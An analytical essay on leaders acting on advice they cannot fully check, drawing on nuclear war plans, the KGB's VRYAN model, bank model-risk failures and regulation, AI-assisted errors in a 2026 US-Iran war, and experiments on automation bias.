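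At the end of the 1980s, a small team of senior Pentagon civilians began a two-year review of the nuclear targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported the results in 1991. The review removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, from a list of about 8,500. About 1,000 of these were in Eastern Europe, where former Soviet allies were no longer enemies, so we can infer little about the quality of the original plan from their removal. But the team also cut reserve airstrips and empty command posts. It changed rules that assigned four or more weapons to a single target and required an unnecessarily high chance of destruction. Kistiakowsky and Burke had complained about the same kinds of rules thirty years earlier.

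Military leaders had asked for the review that gave civilians access, because, as one former senior officer put it, the forces had "grown almost mindlessly". General Lee Butler, the new head of Strategic Air Command, promised Congress that he would go through every target himself. Civilians could have done the arithmetic earlier, but for most of those thirty years they had not been able to see the details, and the officers who controlled the details had little reason to share them.

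### A Soviet index of national power

In the late 1970s the Soviet security service, the KGB, told the ruling Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved one, and the KGB began using it in 1979 under the name VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public description of the model. The Board pieced that description together from secret reports.

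The model reportedly contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software reduced these data to an index of Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. If the index fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo received monthly reports. By 1984 the index had fallen to 45.

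The use of all this data rested on the assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, which none of the data could test. The index could therefore be right about the balance and still mislead its readers. The Board thought an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. American simulations imitating VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But the simulations estimated what an attack would do, not whether the Americans meant to launch one, and a Politburo member who saw only the falling index might easily have missed the difference.

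In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted superiority so that it could win without fighting. The historian Simon Miles (2020) describes the conversation in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drawing on East German files.

The Board described Soviet leaders as "highly dependent" on the model during the early 1980s, but also wrote that it was "not clear" how much VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. It suggested that a computer that expressed the strategic balance as a number would have appealed to men who had almost all trained as engineers. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the index falling below 40. However, the Board found no military plans tied to the model, and no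 evidence that the Politburo had ever made contingency plans based on its results.

In November 1983, NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board believed some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

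Miles thinks this is wrong. Records from several Warsaw Pact countries convinced him that the project, which he calls RYaN, was still at the research stage in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials were still arguing about which warning signs to include. Candidates included full car parks in Washington, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list of 292 signs was not ready until 1986.

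Few of the officials involved seem to have trusted the machine. A senior party official in Moscow said that American computers often mistook flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and he saw no reason to expect Soviet computers to do better. Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time". Miles traces the story that war nearly broke out largely to one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, who himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

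Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but asks whether a different incident might have been more dangerous in such a tense year. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The details are disputed, but the Soviets may have been slow to believe their warning systems because they thought an American attack unlikely, which would have helped protect them from the systems' errors.

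Miles has the better evidence about the exercise, since American officials' belief that Soviet leaders were frightened doesn't show that they were. His evidence about the index is less conclusive, because much of it concerns a list of warning signs that the KGB worked on with its allies, whereas the Board described a measure of national power built on secret Soviet economic data. These may have been two parts of one project, and the KGB may have kept the second to itself. Its archives remain largely closed, so historians cannot check what the Politburo read each month. VRYAN is therefore poor evidence that relying on a machine once brought a government to the edge of war, but better evidence of why a government might want such a machine, since the KGB asked for it when comparing national power had become too complicated for its analysts.

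American leaders had trouble examining their own side's analysis too. In May and August 1984 the US intelligence agencies told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the agencies had little information about what those leaders thought, had explained away facts that did not fit, and had listed few signs that would show the judgement to be wrong. It wanted analysts to rate every serious possibility for its likelihood and for the harm of wrongly dismissing it. If Miles is right, the agencies' conclusion was correct, but the president could not tell from what they wrote how little evidence they had for it.

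### When access is not enough

Secrecy was the main barrier to understanding Moltke's timetable and the SIOP. Railway officers understood the timetable and Air Force planners understood the SIOP, and outsiders could understand them too once they had access. Kaysen needed about a month and the Pentagon team two years. Secrecy has remedies, such as a security clearance, a letter from the president or a general who wants the review to succeed.

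None of these would help the minister whose AI system recommends withdrawing the fleet from the strait. The minister's officers already have all 3,000 pages. If the reasoning is beyond human ability to follow, a higher clearance won't help them understand it, and two more years may not either.

VRYAN would have been an intermediate case. Nobody on the Politburo could have worked through its 40,000 elements, but if the description is accurate, people had chosen them and decided what each one stood for. An engineer could have changed one, run the program again and seen how far the index moved. Automatic training sets the billions of numerical weights in a large language model, and few of them correspond to anything a minister would recognise.

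In a crisis, it may matter less whether a plan is secret or too hard for a leader to understand. The Kaiser had only one evening, so he could not have studied the timetable even if he had been able to understand it. A minister with twelve hours to study an AI system's analysis is not much better off, but can at least have the system redo it within minutes on a different assumption. Wilhelm could not get a second analysis from someone with Moltke's expertise who had never worked on the plan.

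These cases are also a biased sample, because historians study them when something went badly wrong or seemed about to. Leaders have surely followed many other timetables and target lists without understanding them, and no harm resulted, but those cases get little attention. The studied cases therefore show ways that opaque advice can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The largest difference is that a critic of an AI's plan can be less sure that something odd is a mistake. When Kistiakowsky saw five weapons aimed at a base that might be empty, he could be fairly sure it was a mistake, because he understood the purpose of the strike as well as the planners did. If an officer finds something equally odd on page 1,900 of the fleet analysis, it could be an error or a part of the plan that the system understands and the officer does not.

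## What happened when banks relied on models their managers did not understand?

Bank managers could examine their models far more easily than the Kaiser could examine his railway timetable. The analysts who built the models were often on the payroll, and a manager could usually get results under a different assumption the same week. Managers still lost enormous sums by acting on models they had not understood. Regulators use the term "model risk" for the chance of loss or harm from a decision based on a wrong or misused quantitative model.

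### Safe slices of risky loans

Before 2008, American banks pooled thousands of home loans at a time and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into slices. When borrowers defaulted, the bottom slice absorbed the losses first, and the top slice lost money only once the slices below it were gone. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grade debts by how likely investors are to be repaid, gave many top slices AAA, their best grade, even when the loans in the pool were risky.

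A small example shows why the safe slice was supposed to be safe. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting this year, and the safe slice loses money only if 13 or more default. Suppose also that defaults are independent, so one borrower's default doesn't change the chance that another will default. The chance of exactly k defaults is C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k loans out of 100. Summing this for k from 13 to 100 gives the safe slice about a 0.15 percent chance of losing money, or roughly one year in 700.

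But borrowers don't default independently. When house prices fall or unemployment rises, many of them default in the same year. Suppose one year in ten is bad, and a quarter of borrowers default in it. For the average to stay at 5 percent, the default rate in other years must be about 2.8 percent, because 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2.8 is about 5. The chance of 13 or more defaults is then about four in a million in a normal year and 99.9 percent in a bad one. The safe slice therefore loses money about one year in ten, nearly 70 times as often as it would if defaults were independent, even though the average loan is no riskier.

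| How loans default | Average default rate | Chance the safe slice loses money in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 0.15% |
| One bad year in 50 | 5% | about 2% |
| One bad year in ten | 5% | about 10% |
| Independently, but twice as often | 10% | about 20% |

A manager who buys the safe slice because of the 0.15 percent figure can probably pass the first of the four tests of understanding by stating the aim, which is to earn more than government bonds pay in return for a tiny risk. The manager fails the second test, naming the premises the recommendation depends on, because he or she does not know that most of the safety comes from assuming that defaults are independent. That makes it hard to pass the third test, which asks what evidence would reverse the decision. If house prices began to fall in several states at once but few borrowers had yet defaulted, the manager would see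 no particular reason to worry.

The manager could have passed this test without any algebra by asking, "What happens if lots of borrowers default in the same year?" An analyst could have rerun the numbers in minutes to answer.

Managers could not have counted on experience to reveal the problem. In the example, the chance of going ten years without a bad year is about one in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). During those ten years, only 2.8 percent of loans would default annually, so the investment would look even safer than the model had predicted. The rating agencies had a similar problem with real mortgages, because they had little data on how the riskiest new loans behaved when house prices stopped rising.

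Banks also combined slices into new pools and divided them again to create collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Many of the CDO slices received AAA ratings too. Sellers reasoned that mortgages from different parts of the country would not all go bad together. Buying from more places does protect an investor against local slumps, but not against a national one. Suppose an investor owns the safe slices of 100 pools like the one above. If the pools are independent, the chance that three or more of these slices lose money in the same year is roughly 1 in 2,000. If the pools share their bad years, nearly all 100 slices lose money together one year in ten.

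The slump was national. The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), found that the mortgage securities inside CDOs turned out to be highly correlated, as borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky lending had been concentrated. According to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and S&P downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk, starting in July 2007. By early 2009, CDOs accounted for more than half of the nearly $1 trillion that financial institutions had lost since 2007.

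The agencies' models were better than the toy example. Witt (2010), who rated CDOs at Moody's until 2005, listed in his testimony several papers the firm had published on its methods, including one that described a "correlated" distribution of defaults and another that revisited its correlation assumptions for CDOs. So the modellers knew that defaults could cluster, but they had to decide how strongly. In the example, the chance of loss is 2 percent if one year in 50 is bad and 10 percent if one in ten is, and an analyst can't tell from a short run of good years which rate is right. Griffin and Tang cite work by Coval, Jurek and Stafford showing that CDO valuations depended on a high degree of confidence in such inputs.

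Griffin and Tang also list other possible causes of the losses, including fraud and lax standards in mortgage lending. These would have raised the average default rate, and a higher rate does a lot of damage even if defaults are independent, as the 10 percent case shows. A manager who asked only about correlation would have missed this. It would have been better to ask which inputs most affected the AAA rating and what evidence supported their values.

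A second rating was not much of a check either. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering*, found that AAA slices of CDOs were more likely to default if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. If sellers had simply shopped around for the more lenient agency, the slices that satisfied both should have been safer. The result fits better with catering, in which an agency loosens its own standards to compete with a rival. Other evidence points the other way: among structured securities more generally, those with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. The two agencies also disagreed considerably about how correlated defaults would be in a typical CDO. An investor who saw two AAA ratings would naturally have assumed that the agencies agreed, and would have learned more from seeing how their estimates differed.

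The firms that arranged and guaranteed CDOs probably did not know how dangerous the top slices were, since they kept so much of the risk. The FCIC found that the greatest losses fell on arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG. Individual bankers may still have had suspicions and sold the securities anyway. The FCIC describes a business in which more deals meant more fees and bigger bonuses. Bankers could collect a bonus years before the firm took the loss, so they had little financial reason to question the models, though they were well placed to do so.

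### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, a bank known for managing risk well, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades so large that the press named the trader behind them the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces how this happened using internal emails and interviews. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion in spare deposits, made the trades. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts.

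JPMorgan limited such trading partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day in an ordinary market. The bank calculated VaR so that losses should exceed the estimate on about five trading days in 100. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the bank as a whole.

On 16 January 2012, the London trades pushed value-at-risk (VaR) over the limits for both the investment office and the whole bank. A week later, chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. The email requesting the increase said a new VaR model would soon cut the investment office's figure by 44 percent. Both men replied "I approve." Dimon later said he could normally make such decisions in seconds, relying on his risk managers.

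The new model took effect at the end of January and halved the office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million, although the trades had not changed. Someone had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match, but the bank left it at $95 million, so the traders had room to take much more risk. By the end of March, they had tripled the portfolio's net face value from about $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million.

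Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new model, had never designed a VaR model before. He worked alongside the traders, and his supervisor, who oversaw their trading, pressed him to finish quickly. Hagan told investigators that he never fully understood the old model and so didn't know exactly why his own gave lower results. He had thought its results were usually about 20 percent lower, and he mouthed the word "wow" when the investigators told him about the 50 percent drop.

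The old model seems to have overstated the risk, which was a respectable reason to replace it. Hagan said that losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year, when they should have done so about a dozen times. An accurate new model might well have produced a lower number. But the traders also wanted a lower number for reasons other than accuracy. In December 2011 the head of the trading operation had sent his boss a plan for shrinking the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. He expected more than half of the $13 billion reduction to come from changing models.

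Part of the fall in VaR was probably a mistake. Hagan's model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and he spent hours entering data by hand. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the bank's own investigation, which found that a formula for measuring how far a rate had moved divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out at half its true size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or about 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5 percent.

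If a portfolio's prices seem to move half as much, the portfolio will seem roughly half as risky. The formula may not explain the whole drop in estimated risk, because the model had other faults. For instance, it gave some rarely traded contracts the same price day after day, which also made them look less volatile than they were.

Kwak argues that the bank would have caught the error if VaR had doubled instead of halving, because the traders would have had to stop buying and the bank's analysts would have inspected the model to find out why. Since VaR halved, the people most affected by the mistake had no reason to look for it.

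Another measure, the comprehensive risk measure, did show the risk growing. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. For the London portfolio it rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, but because of technical problems the office did not receive the second figure until March. The office's chief market risk officer told the head of trading that the numbers looked like "garbage". The bank's head of model development replied that the latest jump matched $33 billion of new positions and that the model had not changed. The head of trading disputed both the positions and the method.

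The portfolio's losses then almost exactly matched the measure's estimate of what it could lose in an extreme year. The match was partly coincidence, because credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. The estimate was still a good reason to examine the positions before arguing about the model.

The bank's VaR limit was the kind of rule the fourth test requires, one set in advance for when to change course. By accepting a new model without finding out why the reading had halved, the managers effectively doubled the limit. A minister whose AI system suddenly reports that the strait is safe should similarly ask whether the neighbour moved its missiles or somebody updated the software.

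### When everyone has the same plan

People can understand their own model well and still be ruined because others use similar ones. In 1987 many large American funds relied on portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling stock-index futures as share prices fell in order to limit losses. Suppose the rule is to sell 2 percent of the portfolio for every 1 percent fall in the market. This makes sense for a single fund worth $1 billion, which has to sell $20 million and can probably find a buyer. If funds worth $60 billion in total follow the same rule, they have to sell $1.2 billion at about the same moment. Their selling pushes prices down further, which triggers more selling. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurance was not the only cause, but the funds found they could not all sell at the prices their plans assumed.

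The partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who had shared a Nobel prize for work on pricing options. The fund borrowed heavily to bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together, and several banks made much the same bets. When Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest assets and those prices moved further apart. The banks sold to limit their losses, which increased the fund's losses. The fund lost more than $4 billion in a few months, and 14 financial firms put about $3.6 billion into it to prevent a disorderly collapse.

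Ignorance of the mathematics can't explain this failure, because the plan partly assumed that other people would not all need to sell at once, and nobody could have tested that assumption by checking the fund's equations. The same would be true of advice from AI systems that share data and methods.

### What regulators asked for in 2011

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. The guidance attributes model risk mainly to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for something it doesn't fit. It also tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, which was the precaution missing in the CDO market.

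Its main remedy is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and assumptions and get it changed. These critics need incentives to find faults, which are stronger if they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving the model. They also need the technical competence to understand the model, and enough influence, through formal authority, personal standing and support from senior managers, that somebody acts on what they find.

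The guidance, issued nine months before JPMorgan adopted the new model, doesn't rely on a model's users to do this. It warns that they are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them", and Kwak makes the same point about the spreadsheet.

JPMorgan had a Model Review Group that was supposed to provide this kind of challenge. Its reviewers saw that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error and asked for an automated system. But they approved the model before anyone had built one, set no deadline, and never checked whether the work was done. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months. The head of trading had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation, and the bank later found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The OCC received copies of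 emails about the new model at the time and asked no questions.

This suggests that competent reviewers aren't much use without influence, which is consistent with SR 11-7. It is weaker evidence that reviewers with influence succeed. An OCC official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a less hurried approval would have forced the traders to reduce their risk. That is plausible, although the OCC had missed the problem itself. The Pentagon civilians who cut the nuclear target list around 1990 are a more encouraging example, since they had access, expertise and the backing of the officers in charge.

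As with the war plans, people mostly study failures, because Senate committees don't investigate losses that a good review prevented. The regulators drew on their own experience and the industry's when they wrote SR 11-7, which is some evidence for its guidance, but that experience is hard for outsiders to check. A better test would be to plant known errors in a set of models, give the models to review teams with different degrees of independence and authority, and count how many errors each team found and how many the developers then fixed.

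### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and says that the people doing it need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. Under it, banks should still consider errors that could affect several models at once, examine a model's design, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it.

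Much of the rest of the guidance is looser than the old version. Under it, banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that regulators now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. They also dropped detailed passages on testing VaR models against past results, checking computer code, and the pay and reporting lines of people who review models. According to Orrick, banks had complained that examiners were applying the old guidance too rigidly, especially to small community banks.

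Sparing small banks paperwork designed for JPMorgan is reasonable, but some of the changes also affect the largest banks. Under SR 26-2, an urgent business need may justify using a model before its validation is finished, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. The London traders would certainly have claimed such a need. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets" from its definition of a model. Hagan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, but its faulty step was a simple division.

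The largest omission from SR 26-2, set out in a footnote, is generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The regulators say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, and banks are meant to decide for themselves what controls the excluded systems need. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

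There are good reasons not to apply the old methods unchanged. A bank can compare a VaR model with about 250 daily results a year, but it has no similar way to score a 40-page memo advising it to buy a competitor. Even SR 11-7 covered only models with quantitative output, so its definition would have excluded much of what a language model writes. An AI company may also replace a system before a bank has finished validating it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece critical of the gap in the guidance, agrees that forcing large language models into the old framework was slowing careful use of them.

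The American Banker piece criticizes the regulators for removing the old framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, a model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work together, each may use another's output as its input, so a mistake can spread through the whole process with no one clearly responsible for it. The piece predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge these systems, which would leave banks guessing what answer is acceptable.

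The exclusion may also encourage banks to replace statistical models with generative ones. If a bank does this with a lending model, the guidance no longer applies, although the new model does the same job and is probably harder to understand. The regulators should have dropped only the statistical tests for these systems and kept effective challenge, even if the detailed rules had to wait. Effective challenge doesn't require a numerical output, since a reviewer can ask what a memo assumes, what it leaves out and what would change its conclusion.

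Paying reviewers to find faults and giving them the power to block decisions would not have made them more competent to judge those decisions. JPMorgan's reviewers could recognise a badly run spreadsheet, and any credit analyst could have explained why it matters whether borrowers default together. If an AI system reasons better than everyone available to review it, a bank or government can still give reviewers the same incentive and power, but they may not be able to tell which decisions to block.

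## Do people who take advice from AI still judge for themselves?

A reviewer who could catch a mistake may still not look for it. This happened at least twice in the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, once with a chatbot's misreading of a cargo list and once with an outdated entry in a target database. A commonly suspected cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

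### A ship and a school

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were in the air, when officials checked the report more closely. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it using AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

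The analyst used AI twice, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's report. First, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI format the finding as a standard official intelligence report and circulated the report.

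Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers this a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said publicly what the analyst saw or checked. It is less true of the people who prepared the boarding, because they trusted a familiar kind of document and apparently didn't know a machine was involved. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's raw answer, somebody might have asked about it sooner, so the formatting may have done as much harm as the original error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always neglected to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

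The second mistake killed people on 28 February, the first day of the war, when American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives two lower counts: a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and the Minab prosecutor reported 156, including 120 schoolchildren.

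The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances and a painted sports field. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, it still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that nobody had linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report.

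Staff then loaded the outdated record, along with many others, into the Maven targeting software. In the Iran war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. The Pentagon's chief AI officer explained in a talk, described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that Maven also proposed which unit should strike a target and how. The software recommended the Minab site as a target for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

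*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials blamed the strike on bad intelligence, old satellite images and overreliance on Maven. Some users had expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

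Other insiders blame people. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts compiled over decades (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

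These accounts are mostly compatible. The wrong label was older than Maven, and planners working on paper from the same database could have hit the same building. But software that cuts work on target lists from hours to minutes also produces far more targets to check, and the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who might have checked them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken that person 250 hours, or about six working weeks. According to Torpey, nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

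Ordinary checking could have caught both mistakes. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and the officials who finally questioned the report on the ship found the problem before anyone boarded. In both cases, humans could have followed the reasoning but skipped the checks. The minister with 3,000 pages about the strait faces a different problem, but a government that doesn't check easy claims is unlikely to do better with difficult ones.

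Two cases are also weak evidence of how often this happens. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but no public record shows how many bad recommendations they have caught. Experiments are more useful here because researchers can decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

### Accepting bad advice

In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Half also had an automated aid that announced when something needed attention. The gauges showed the correct information throughout, and the researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very good but imperfect. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with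 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of students followed the recommendation.

Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some wrong on purpose.

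| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got most of these scans wrong. The first scans in the experiment all came with correct suggestions, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. A real system that is usually right would also give readers a reason to trust it.

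Better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He randomly gave some of them recommendations from a better algorithm and others from a worse one. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its choice automatically. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse algorithm, who kept making an effort and learned when to overrule it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect.

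This may be reasonable rather than lazy, since checking an adviser that is nearly always right rarely turns up a mistake, and recruiters have other work to do. But the recruiters with the better algorithm got worse results overall, so they had cut their effort by more than the improvement in its advice justified. With a good enough algorithm, even a recruiter who never checked its advice would do better than an attentive one with poor software, but Dell'Acqua's experiment doesn't show how good the algorithm would have to be.

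Knowing more about AI may help people judge its advice, but knowing a little can be worse than knowing nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and officers on duty might behave differently.

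Training doesn't fully protect against bad AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were randomly assigned to receive AI advice that was either sound or contained deliberate errors in half the cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors who saw the errors still scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. Since every doctor in the trial had the training, it can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

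### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice they should have taken. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI tool that was more accurate than most of them. On average the tool did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own first impressions. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

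People who consult an AI sometimes miss the right answer even when the AI could give it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users often left out important facts, and when a model mentioned the right condition among others, they did not always pick it.

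The largest summary of such experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is now somewhat old. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Humans with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and where the AI alone was better than the humans alone.

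Two of the pooled experiments show the pattern. In one, people identifying birds from photographs were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent. The bird experts seem to have known when to trust themselves, while the people reading hotel reviews did barely better than guessing and had little basis for overruling the AI.

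Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a reviewer rejects 60 percent of a system's wrong answers but also 5 percent of its right ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer fixes 0.60 × *e* of all answers and spoils 0.05 × (1 − *e*). The same reviewer, equally careful each time, therefore improves the results of a system that errs often but worsens those of a system that rarely errs.

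| System alone | Wrong answers fixed, per 100 | Right answers spoiled, per 100 | System with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right | 12 | 4 | 88% |
| 90% right | 6 | 4.5 | 91.5% |
| 99% right | 0.6 | about 5 | about 94.7% |

A reviewer could improve on the last system's answers only if they were at least 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Few people can tell right answers from wrong ones that reliably on difficult questions.

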